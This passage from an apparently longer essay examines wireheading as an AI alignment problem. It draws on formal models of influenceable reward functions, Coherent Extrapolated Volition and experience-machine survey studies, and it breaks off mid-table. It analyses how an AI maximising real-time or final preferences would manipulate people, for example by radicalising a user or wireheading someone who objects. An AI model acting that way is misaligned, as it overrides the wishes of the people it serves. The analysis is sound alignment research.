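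Yu's approach has the advantage of allowing changes that do seem good. A man who desperately wants to be taller but can't grow would be better off if he came to like his height. Dorsey thinks self-interest gives us reason to get what we already want but never to change what we want, which seems too strict in this case. Yu's view also leaves room for people who would welcome the wire. If someone wants to lose her present desires, the sums come out in favour of helping her do it.

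### The debit view and its costs

Singer introduced the debit view to explain why we can't make up for killing one person by creating another who is just as well off. As McMahan recounts, Herbert Hart had objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire should be able to outweigh it too. Forced wireheading raises the same problem within a single life, since it replaces a person's wants with new ones while the person survives, at least in body.

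Singer answered that we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. In his view, creating a want puts a debit in a "moral ledger", and satisfying the want only cancels it. If that is right, satisfying any number of newly created wants can't make up for thwarting the wants people already have.

The debit view rejects wireheading only if the erased wants still count as debits. McMahan mentions in passing that losing a frustrated desire might end the deprivation. In that case wireheading would score 0, because the woman would have no unsatisfied wants left, and an ordinary life would still score −40, so the debit view would endorse wireheading. Singer can't easily accept that losing a desire removes its debit, because his objection to killing depends on still counting the victim's desire to live, which death also erases.

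McMahan thinks the debit view fails for other reasons. If satisfying a want only brings us back to zero, satisfied wants can never make a life good, and the best possible life is no better than never having lived. Any ordinary life contains some frustration, so it would be wrong to have children. Singer tried to avoid this conclusion by adding that pleasure, love and knowledge have value whether or not anyone wants them. He must then say how this value compares with that of satisfying wants. If no amount of it can outweigh frustrated wants, having children is still wrong. If it can outweigh a child's future frustrations, enough of it could also outweigh an existing person's desire to live. By the same reasoning, enough bliss could outweigh a refusal to wirehead.

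McMahan also argues that gaining new desires and satisfying them is part of a good life. Someone who has finished writing a novel needs another project, and the effort she puts into it is valuable too. He adds that new desires make a person's life better only if she keeps a high degree of psychological continuity, meaning the connections of memory, character and intention that give her reason to care about her own future. A new hobby meets this condition, but an operation that replaces everything she cares about with a desire for bliss probably doesn't.

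His own solution is to accept moral constraints against harming and killing innocent people. These constraints hold even when breaking them would produce a better total, though he doesn't think they are absolute. Zinke also looks beyond preference satisfaction. She considers the principle that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. This handles the pop star and honeymoon cases, and it keeps people out of the preference adjustment machine. But Zinke thinks the principle has to be justified by something like autonomy, which a pure preference utilitarian doesn't value for its own sake.

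Among billions of people, some wants always conflict, so they can't all be satisfied. An AI could therefore also use the principle to justify changing somebody's wants at any time. Designers would have to specify whose wants it may change, how far, and whether it must ask first.

### Creating minds that want only bliss

When these rules work, they all protect people who already exist. Suppose an AI leaves 1,000 people to live ordinary lives and uses spare resources to create a million minds that want only bliss. It hasn't changed anybody's preferences, so it hasn't hijacked anyone. If every want counts once it exists, the people contribute 60,000 points over ten periods and the new minds contribute 100 million. Zinke notes that her machine would produce more satisfaction if it also created new subjects.

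If only present wants count, the new minds neither add to the total nor subtract from it. The decision then depends on what the 1,000 people want for the rest of the universe. If they care strongly that it should contain art and friendship, the AI has a reason not to fill it with bliss. If they don't mind what happens in distant galaxies, their preferences give it no such reason, and even a small consideration in favour of the new minds could lead it to create them.

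The word "present" also causes trouble. By the second period the million minds exist, and their wants are as present as anyone's. An AI that updates its count would find that they outnumber the people a thousand to one, and might use the people's land to produce more bliss. Designers could prevent this by counting only the wants that existed when they switched the AI on, but then the AI would ignore children born later. Counting children but excluding minds the AI had designed may be sensible, but it requires a reason for treating the two differently, which preference satisfaction doesn't supply.

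On the debit view, creating blissful minds is pointless, since a mind whose every want is satisfied scores 0. But a child who goes on to live like the woman in the example scores −40, so an AI that followed this view would choose wireheads over ordinary children if it had to populate the future with one or the other.

Kaufman finds it hard to accept that the AI should ignore beings who don't exist yet. A future with many more happy people seems to him much better than one with ten billion, even though the extra people don't exist now and so have no preferences about it.

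### A model in which preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a mathematical version of the problem. Researchers often model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process, in which the AI takes an action at each step, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In the paper's model, the reward function can change too. A person's "cognitive state" at step $t$, written $\theta_t$, includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_{\theta_t}$ is the reward function by which she then scores what the AI does. The AI's actions can affect both the world and $\theta_{t+1}$.

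In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first scores being shown them at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at 100. Three ways of adding up his scores over $H$ steps correspond to rules in the ten-period example:

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

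$$U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the AI's action. The initial rule uses the preferences Bob starts with, the real-time rule uses those he has at each step, and the final rule uses those he ends up with. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories at each of $H$ steps scores $-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$ by the real-time rule. An AI using this rule will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. By the final rule, converting him is worthwhile even if the AI plans only one step ahead.

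Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about the real-time rule. Suppose a person has one of two reward functions, and the AI can permanently switch her from the first to the second. If the switch leads to a higher long-run average reward than the AI could achieve without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the switch. Wireheading closely fits this case. Suppose the woman hates the operation so much that it subtracts 1,000 points at the start. Bliss then adds 4 more points a period than an ordinary life would, so the AI makes up the loss after 250 periods. However strongly she objects, an AI that plans far enough ahead will still choose the operation.

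They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose judgement counts or in what the AI may do to change it.

| Notion of alignment | What the AI aims for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfy the preferences people have at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Satisfy the preferences people end up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
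| Initial reward | Satisfy the preferences people start with | Can lock those preferences in or make people miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | Satisfy the preferences people would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better ones, and still permits some unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfy preferences at each step without altering how they develop | Often leaves the AI little to do |
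| Myopic reward | Satisfy preferences one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do, and permits influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Satisfy one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences a person could come to have | Often permits nothing except inaction |

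The initial rule prevents the AI from wireheading the woman who doesn't want it, but it has faults. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts work, the AI will keep him one, and will turn him back if he recovers. It would treat someone who was already a wirehead the same way. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, though he will be unhappy the whole time.

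Changing how far ahead an AI plans removes some kinds of influence and encourages others. Planning only one step ahead can stop an AI from working over a long period to change people, but such an AI will choose clickbait, which pleases users at once and disappoints them later. An AI that plans further ahead may not.

The privileged rule covers proposals to use the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Carroll and colleagues have no objection to the rule if the chosen preferences lead to good behaviour, but their model gives designers no way to choose them. They show that the numbers in Bob's example also fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics alone can't distinguish indoctrination from education.

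ParetoUD, which is short for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability", is their own proposal. It allows the AI to follow a plan $\pi$ only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the plan of doing nothing and $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score by the preferences in state $\theta$. Among the plans that pass, the AI must choose one that no other passing plan improves on by some preferences without doing worse by others. In the ten-period example this rules wireheading out, because the woman's present wants score it at 0 and doing nothing at 60. But every state of mind she could reach gets the same veto, including states that only manipulation would produce. If an AI could turn her into somebody who hated medicine, that possible person could stop it from curing her now.

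The model has no direct way to represent a wish about one's own preferences, such as Faith's desire to keep her ambition. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding one by letting people score the change from one reward function to another. That could help an AI tell welcome from unwelcome influence, but it would still have to decide whether to use the score the person gives before the change or after it.

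### Limits on how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD is so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want in any case. They propose setting limits on how an AI may shape people's preferences as they form. The AI would try to increase people's true well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five constraints that they call "meta-preferences":

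- "inner coherence", which limits conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values;
- "reflective endorsement", which requires that she doesn't look back on the whole course of events with too much regret;
- "bounded influence", which limits how far the AI may shift her preferences;
- "epistemic integrity", which forbids making her factual beliefs less accurate;
- "empowerment under uncertainty", which tells the AI to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

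A wirehead could satisfy several of these constraints. She wants only bliss, so her preferences don't conflict. She counts as endorsing what happened, because Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by her final preferences. She also doesn't need to believe anything false. The empowerment constraint would count against an irreversible operation, but only while the AI was uncertain about her preferences.

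Most of the protection therefore has to come from bounded influence. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person is expected to have under the AI's plan with those she would be expected to have under some baseline. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the two at step $t$, the constraint is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for every } t.$$

They describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on how fast preferences may shift. As written, it limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any time, which is stronger because an AI couldn't get around it by wireheading her gradually. If an ordinary person and a wirehead are a distance of 1 apart, setting $\delta_{\max}$ at 0.2 would rule wireheading out, however much the AI thought it would increase her well-being. The limit also avoids the weakness in Yu's approach, since more intense bliss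 doesn't relax it.

The same limit could block changes that people need. Recovering from an addiction or leaving a cult may involve a large shift in what somebody wants. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, violence or discrimination. For education, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. They leave open how to measure the distance, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use, and they present the mathematics as a sketch. The constraint would give no protection if designers chose a baseline in which most people were already heading toward wireheading.

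The constraint also applies only to people whose preferences would have developed without the AI. A mind that an AI designs from the start to want bliss has no such baseline, so a limit on influence doesn't settle whether the AI may create it.

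## What people would want if they knew how it felt

If an AI is to serve one privileged set of preferences, a common suggestion is to use idealized preferences, the ones a person would have if she were better informed and reasoned better. In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked without helping him get the diamond.

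Most people who refuse wireheading have never felt it, so they might be in Fred's position. If they would choose it once they had felt it, an AI that served their idealized preferences would endorse wireheading, even though its designers built it to respect what people want.

### The fully informed adviser

Philosophers had already used similar ideas to explain what it is for something to be good for a person. In a 1986 essay, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), Peter Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and flawless reasoning about how to reach his goals. He calls this improved version of the person A+. What is good for A is, roughly, what A+ would want himself to seek if he had to take A's place.

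Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know this and want the real one to drink clear liquids. Railton doesn't ask what the informed Lonnie would want for himself, because the added information could change what he wants. For instance, the informed Lonnie would have no use for a medical guide that the real one might badly need. Overlooking such changes is what philosophers call the conditional fallacy, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes Railton's account as an attempt to avoid it.

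*Ideal Decisions* (2005) asks whether something is in a person's interests because their idealized self would choose it, or whether the idealized self would choose it because it is in the person's interests. Railton holds the second view. Facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and the same facts explain why his idealized self would recommend them. On this view, if a person's idealized self recommended the wire, that would be evidence that bliss was good for the person, but the recommendation wouldn't make it good.

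Lonnie can also learn what is good for him without an adviser. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he happens to drink some 7-Up and feels better, and after several trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill. Railton thinks people often learn this way, because they tend to feel better when they get what they need. A wire would make someone feel good whether or not she had what she needed. So if she tried it and came to want more, that wouldn't by itself show that she had learned what was good for her. A hedonist would disagree, because hedonists think feeling good is what she needed.

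David Sobel and Connie Rosati criticized accounts like Railton's in the 1990s. Sobel argued that the idealization removes limitations that help shape our capacity to value things as we do. Somebody who vividly remembered a thousand love affairs couldn't know what a first love is like, because part of it is having nothing to compare it with. An adviser who has to know every possible life may therefore be unable to know some of them. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An adviser who had felt every pleasure might care about quite different things. If the adviser recommended the wire, the actual person could reasonably wonder why that opinion should matter to her.

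### Extrapolating everybody

Yudkowsky extended idealization from one person to humanity. Under his proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition or CEV, a very powerful AI would work out what people would want if:

- they knew more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was;
- they thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better, so that they found simple solutions they now miss;
- they were more the people they wish they were, so that a man who believes hatred never justifies killing wouldn't have the AI act on his hatred;
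- they had grown up further together, influencing one another instead of each reasoning alone.

The AI would act on the results only where they converge and where people's wishes support one another. It would also respect people's wishes about which of their desires to count and how to interpret them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example in which nearly everyone would want the AI to stop paperclip maximizers from eating them, but people would disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the paperclip maximizers and leave the toppings alone.

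CEV counts only the changes in what people want that come from learning facts, considering arguments and understanding themselves better, so it can differ from what they will want. Arbital gives the example of an AI that does nothing for a thousand years, during which people might accidentally bliss themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. CEV would ignore an endorsement of wireheading that came from such an accident, but it could still include one that people would reach through knowledge and argument.

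Yudkowsky also thought the AI should be slower to act on advice from our distant future selves than to heed their warnings. He imagines an 80 per cent chance that these selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand. That might not be a good reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it would probably be a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same rule, if our future selves endorsed wireheading for reasons that made no sense to us now, the AI couldn't wirehead us on that basis. But later in the same paper Yudkowsky decided that this rule might not belong in the AI's initial procedure, so CEV doesn't guarantee the protection.

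### The ice cream and the anti-wirehead

In January 2010, in the comments on denisbider's argument for wireheading everyone, Wei Dai asked people who said they didn't want to be wireheads how they knew, since they had never tried it. Someone who had never felt much pain might agree to a year of torture in exchange for an extra year of ordinary life, which would be a mistake. Wei Dai thought people who refuse bliss might be making a similar one. An AI could check by working out what they would prefer if they knew how bliss felt.

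Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, replied that an experience can change what a person wants without showing that she was wrong before. Liking and wanting are separable, so a wireheaded person could enjoy every minute and want it either to continue or to stop, depending on how she had been rewired.

He illustrated this with the "anti-wirehead", a person rewired to feel excruciating pain and to compulsively seek it whenever it stops. She could say that she had been mistaken about not wanting this, but few people would think her approval made the operation acceptable. By the same reasoning, a wirehead's approval doesn't by itself justify wireheading.

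Wei Dai pointed out that this wasn't his argument, and Sotala corrected the post. Wei Dai had asked what a person would want now if she knew how wireheading felt, not what she would want after the operation. Anti-wireheading fails this test because anyone who knew what the agony was like would refuse it.

He then offered an example in which knowing how something feels clearly helps. Suppose you haven't tasted either of two ice creams, and you prefer the red one because you like red. An AI predicts that if you knew how they tasted, you would choose the blue one. Surely you would switch. Sotala agreed that he would, but only because he had wanted the better-tasting ice cream all along and now knew which it was. If he had wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue, the prediction wouldn't have changed his choice. Similarly, someone who wants the best life without wireheading can decline it while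 knowing that it would feel better than anything else. Wei Dai answered that such a person doesn't know how good "best" is. Sotala conceded that finding out might sway some people, but he doubted it would sway many.

The title of Sotala's post is too strong if "want" has its ordinary meaning. One commenter described a man who refuses sushi, gives in, and then eats it all the time. We would naturally say he was mistaken about not wanting it. Another commenter explained that wireheading seems different because the man wrongly expected to dislike sushi, while people who refuse the wire correctly expect to enjoy it immensely. In a third case from the same discussion, someone forces a committed vegetarian to eat beef, and he likes it so much that he can't stop, although eating it distresses him. He wasn't mistaken in refusing beef, because taste was never his reason.

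### Which changes count as corrections

Wei Dai proposed sorting changes in what people want into eight kinds, most of which he took from a commenter called Andreas. The table lists the verdicts he suggested on them in the comments on Sotala's post, with invented examples of a woman who at first refuses the wire.

| Kind of change | Wei Dai's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving a logical uncertainty | Acceptable | She works out that two of her principles conflict |
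| Updating on new evidence | Acceptable | She learns that the bliss doesn't fade with use |
| Correcting a past error in reasoning | Acceptable | She finds that she counted one cost twice |
| Forgetting information | It depends | She forgets the friends she would have missed |
| Making a new error in reasoning | Unacceptable | She miscalculates how long the bliss would last |
| Unintentional physical change, such as brain damage | Unacceptable | An injury destroys her interest in anything else |
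| Intentional physical change | It depends | A surgeon makes her want bliss |
| Other | It depends | Her tastes shift as she gets older |

Sotala wasn't sure that even the acceptable changes would be all right if the person didn't want to update. Another commenter insisted that nobody should rewire his brain without his informed consent. These worries apply to changing a real mind. An AI can leave a person unchanged and still predict what she would want if she knew more, just as Fred's friend can work out that Fred would prefer box B. Her consent matters when the AI acts on the prediction. Wei Dai said he had never suggested wireheading people by force, only that they shouldn't be so sure they don't want it.

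Wei Dai classed knowing how bliss feels as new evidence. Railton's account supports this, since it requires the adviser's knowledge to be vivid. But Sotala argued that remembering happiness doesn't make a person as happy as she was at the time. If an AI added a bare memory of bliss to its model of her mind, with no emotions attached, the memory would only store in another form what she already knew, that wireheading feels better than anything else, so it shouldn't change what she wants. A memory that came with a longing to feel the bliss again might well change what she wants, but the AI would have put the longing there, which looks more like an intentional physical change than new evidence.

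Suppose a woman values a life by adding its pleasure to its other goods, such as friendship and discovery. Her ordinary life has 6 units of pleasure and 20 of other goods. She expects bliss to be worth 10 units, so she refuses it. Two different changes could reverse her choice.

| | Ordinary life | Bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 6 + 20 = 26 | 10 |
| She learns that bliss feels far better than she expected | 6 + 20 = 26 | 50 |
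| She comes to care much less about other goods | 6 + 2 = 8 | 10 |

If she learns that bliss is worth 50 by her own standard, she has corrected an estimate, like the person choosing ice cream. But she might instead find that bliss feels exactly as she expected and come to care less about her friends, in which case she has learned nothing about bliss.

In practice the two changes may be hard to tell apart. She can only learn that the bliss is worth 50 by noticing how strongly it draws her, and a strong enough pull could also make everything else seem less important. Wei Dai's best case for trusting people who have felt bliss is the comparison with torture. A man who has been tortured will usually care more about avoiding it than one who has only read about it, and most people would trust his judgement more. So a critic can't simply dismiss such effects as corruption.

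But we don't trust everything a person wants during torture. If he betrays his friends to make the pain stop, we don't conclude that he never cared about them. We give more weight to what he thinks once he has recovered. An AI could consider what the woman would want after the bliss had ended and her craving for it had faded, when she could think clearly about her friends again. By then, though, she might have only the kind of pale memory that Sotala thought would change nothing. If the AI instead tried to give her equally vivid knowledge of bliss and every ordinary good at once, it would face Sobel's objection that nobody can know them all in this way.

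### Different routes to different wants

Even if designers agreed on which changes to allow, the order of those changes could affect the result. A commenter on Sotala's post suggested that an AI should make only the changes a person currently wants, then ask what further changes the resulting person would want, and so on until she wanted no more. The commenter realized that different orders would almost certainly lead to different results.

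Suppose the AI can give its model of a woman vivid knowledge of how bliss feels, and can also let her spend a year thinking about the people and projects she cares about. If it starts with the bliss, she might choose wireheading and skip the year of thought. If the year of thought comes first, she might refuse to experience the bliss for fear of what it would do to her. Each version of her would be content to stay as she was, so the AI would have found two stable but contradictory answers to what she really wants.

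*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares two people whose knowledge differs much more: a hunter-gatherer who wants to succeed at hunting and become chief, and a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life could end up with every cell off. If learning what the scientist knows would give the hunter-gatherer the scientist's interests, it is unclear in what sense the hunter-gatherer already had them.

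Yudkowsky accepted that CEV might have several stable end points, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. This is reasonable if the end points differ only in small ways. But if one puts everyone in permanent bliss and another puts nobody in it, people will disagree about whether both are nice. His requirement that the AI leave options open where the results diverge would help, provided the AI explored enough routes to notice the divergence. CEV therefore depends heavily on how far people's idealized wishes agree, and *time to think about asi constitutions* calls CEV's assumptions about this rather strong.

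A person could also end up wireheading through steps that each seem harmless. One commenter argued that people would welcome most small improvements to their minds, and then the next ones, until they were just short of total wireheading and could see that it was "the way to be". But a slightly different person approves each step. If every step made a woman care 5 per cent less about everything except bliss, then after 100 steps she would have $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent, of her original concern. An AI can guard against this by comparing each new version of her with the original woman, and Yudkowsky wants the AI to track the growing distance between them.

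The same commenter thought that an AI would be right to "fix" someone who refused the wire, as a doctor would treat a depressed patient. But a drug that restores a depressed man's interest in his family and a wire that removes that interest both change his brain and make him feel better. Calling the drug a cure and the wire an injury requires some idea of what a healthy mind cares about, and a hedonist's idea may differ from her critic's. Arbital acknowledges that even terms such as "know more" seem to be value-laden.

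Designers can't avoid this by asking what a wiser person would allow, because they would first have to say what makes someone wiser. Yudkowsky thinks the process has to start from people's present judgements. The AI can ask what definition of wisdom people would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then ask again using that definition. But somebody still has to decide what the AI should do first.

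### Discovery or error

People have good reason to treat an AI's endorsement of wireheading as a discovery, like Fred's learning where the diamond is, if the AI reaches it only by correcting errors of fact and reasoning, reaches it regardless of the order of the corrections, and can explain it so that they agree. If the endorsement appears only after the AI has simulated their experience of bliss, it could still be right, but it could just as easily be an effect of the simulation, so the AI has no good reason to wirehead people who refuse. Yudkowsky says that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement settles the matter.

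Horror at the result doesn't prove that it is a mistake, however. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing their country in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and approve it or stop the AI. A judge who stopped everything shocking would also have stopped much of the moral progress since 1800. But a mistaken veto would usually be easier to undo than permanent bliss.

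The evidence also depends on how readily the procedure endorses things it shouldn't. Suppose designers think there is a 0.05 chance that well-informed people really would want the wire, and the procedure always endorses it if they would. If simulated bliss is so compelling that the procedure also endorses the wire 90 per cent of the time when they wouldn't, an endorsement raises the chance only to

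$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.9}\approx0.06.$$

If a more careful procedure made this mistake only 10 per cent of the time, the chance would rise to about 0.34. These numbers are invented, but designers could roughly estimate the real error rate by trying the procedure on cases where they are confident of the answer. For example, they could use it to work out whether people who don't use heroin would want a lifelong addiction if they knew how the drug felt. If the result was yes for most of them, a result in favour of wireheading would mean very little.

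## What people say they would choose

The reply that wireheading "isn't what we value" depends partly on what people actually value. For decades, philosophers' main evidence about this was a thought experiment. Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) describes a machine that can give a person any experience she wants, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two. While inside, she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

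Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. Finally, the machine confines us to a world no deeper than people can make. He then imagined adding a "transformation machine", which would give us whatever character we liked, and a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result we could have produced. He thought we would still be dissatisfied, because these machines would live our lives for us.

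People's answers about the machine may not apply to the wire, because the machine supplies a whole simulated life and a wire supplies only pleasure. People who refuse the machine because they want to do things have the same reason to refuse the wire. But those who refuse because they don't want to be deceived may not have that reason to refuse the wire, since a wirehead needn't believe anything false. People who accept the machine may want the simulated novel and friends, and have no interest in pleasure alone.

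### Starting inside the machine

Nozick's readers start outside the machine, so they might refuse it only because they prefer to stay where they are. Psychologists call such a preference *status quo bias* when it is unreasonable. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation by reversing the offer. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man in sunglasses comes to your door, apologizes, and explains that your brain is in an experience machine by mistake and your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to leave.

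De Brigard gave groups of about 24 students different descriptions of life outside the machine. In the group told it was life in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 50 per cent in the group told it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco and 59 per cent in the group told only that it was nothing like the life they knew.

Nearly all the students would have left in every version if they had cared only about reality, and nearly all would have left for Monaco if they had cared only about pleasure. So something else kept half of those offered Monaco in the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* illustrates status quo bias with the 13 per cent who chose reality, but that figure comes from the prison version, in which leaving also meant a miserable life. The Monaco version is better evidence, but it had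 only 24 people, so the true share could easily be between 30 and 70 per cent.

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people who left the machine would lose their friends and familiar surroundings, and that wanting to keep these isn't a bias. He put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, stressing that they would have to start their lives over, and 71 per cent said they would stay. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, accepts that Smith's explanation fits De Brigard's results as well as status quo bias does. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the refusals partly to status quo bias, along with aversion to risk. He also points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. But those users meet real people, so this doesn't show that they would be happy with simulated friends.

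### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested several wordings on first-year students of philosophy and marketing. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 text, only 16 per cent wanted to plug in. About 80 others read about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. The students were asked to leave aside his family and society and pick what would be best for Boris himself, and 55 per cent chose the machine.

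Weijers reached this result in three steps. Rewriting Nozick's story to remove distractions raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Having people choose for a stranger raised it by another 12, and giving the stranger a past in both worlds added 12 more. Weijers' earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, had called status quo bias the best explanation of why people refuse. Judging by the later figures, that bias seems to explain at most 24 of the 40 points, and perhaps less, because choosing for a stranger changes more than the starting point. People choosing for themselves know whom they love and what they are working on. They know nothing like this about the stranger, so his pleasure is one of the few things they can consider.

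Boris would also have much more fun in the machine, so people could choose it for him and still think reality matters. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 online workers. This time 73, or 90 per cent, chose reality for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. A hedonist should have had no preference, but only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

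The two results are compatible. Suppose each person gives reality some weight $w$, and chooses the machine when it offers more than $w$ in extra pleasure. Cosker-Rowland set the extra pleasure at zero, so the 90 per cent result shows only that most people's $w$ is above zero. Weijers made the machine life "vastly more enjoyable", and about half of his students thought this outweighed reality, at least for Boris. Neither study measures $w$. To do that, researchers would have to vary the extra pleasure and see where people changed their minds.

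### Pills and families

In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a short version of Nozick's machine with an "experience pill". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent accepted the machine and 53 per cent the pill. The pill changes how people feel but leaves their view of the world intact, so they would still see their real friends. Hindriks and Douven also tested a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, which lets researchers compare the appeal of feeling good with that of functioning better.

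In one respect the experience pill is closer to wireheading than the machine is, because it produces good feelings directly. Its greater popularity therefore weakens the inference that people who refuse the machine would also refuse wireheading. But taking a pill and going home to one's family is very different from being put into permanent bliss by an AI. The result suggests that many people don't object to artificial pleasure as such, provided they can keep the rest of their lives.

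Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much family and friends matter to this choice. He asked 140 American online workers whether, setting aside the effect on others, it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them far more enjoyment, no illness, and simulated versions of their favourite people. Of these, 42 per cent said they should accept. He told another 101 workers that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever they chose, and 68 per cent of this group said they should accept. When people in these surveys say they value reality, much of what they value may therefore be the company of particular people. The other 32 per cent still refused, although staying outside meant living without their family and friends.

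The workers who accepted the first offer tended to be more interested in virtual reality and to have felt depressed more often in the past week. Those who reported flourishing lives were more likely to refuse. Weijers warns that some of these patterns may be due to chance, because he tested many variables without correcting for the number. Most of the patterns disappeared in the second survey.

### Whether philosophers answer better

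Guido Löhr gave several versions of the story to philosophers and to other people to test whether confusion in the answers comes from a lack of philosophical training. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent. Some people who chose reality gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story or added something to it, as when one philosopher objected that his girlfriend would be sad. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others gave reasons of this kind.

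Philosophers may also have learned the expected answer from textbooks. *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (Daily Nous, 2023) describes a study in which Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed 226 philosophy undergraduates for three and a half years. The students' judgements about well-known philosophical cases changed, apparently because they had learned the standard verdicts. So agreement among philosophers that one shouldn't enter the machine is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

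Some of Löhr's participants refused the machine for themselves but advised a stranger to enter it. These answers are inconsistent if the question is whether reality is good for everybody, but they can be sensible if, for example, the participant is happily married and doesn't know whether the stranger is.

### A choice with something at stake

People who answer these surveys don't have to live with the result. Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* instead had participants choose for another person. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2023), a public register of economics experiments, describes what appears to be the same design. A participant called Alex will receive two economics books. He would rather have copies with handwritten notes from the authors than copies with fake notes, but nobody, including him, could tell them apart afterwards. Other participants say how much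 of Alex's cash bonus they would give up to get him the real notes, both when he will learn which he has and when he won't.

Arrieta Zefferino found that 42 per cent of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of what he believed, 22 per cent treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29 per cent cared about both. So 71 per cent gave some weight to what was true. Only a few dollars were at stake, so the result is weak evidence about how people would weigh authenticity against a lifetime of bliss. But the experiment involves no tanks or electrodes, and it closely matches a choice an AI might face, between giving someone what he wants and giving him a perfect fake.

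### Which reasons an AI should count

Philosophers use the experience machine to test whether anything besides experience makes a life go well for the person living it, so they try to exclude other reasons for refusing to plug in, such as duties to one's children. Someone designing an AI to respect people's wishes has a different purpose and ought to consider some of the reasons that philosophers exclude.

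| Reason for refusing | Evidence that reality matters to a person's own good? | Should the AI count it? |
|---|---|---|
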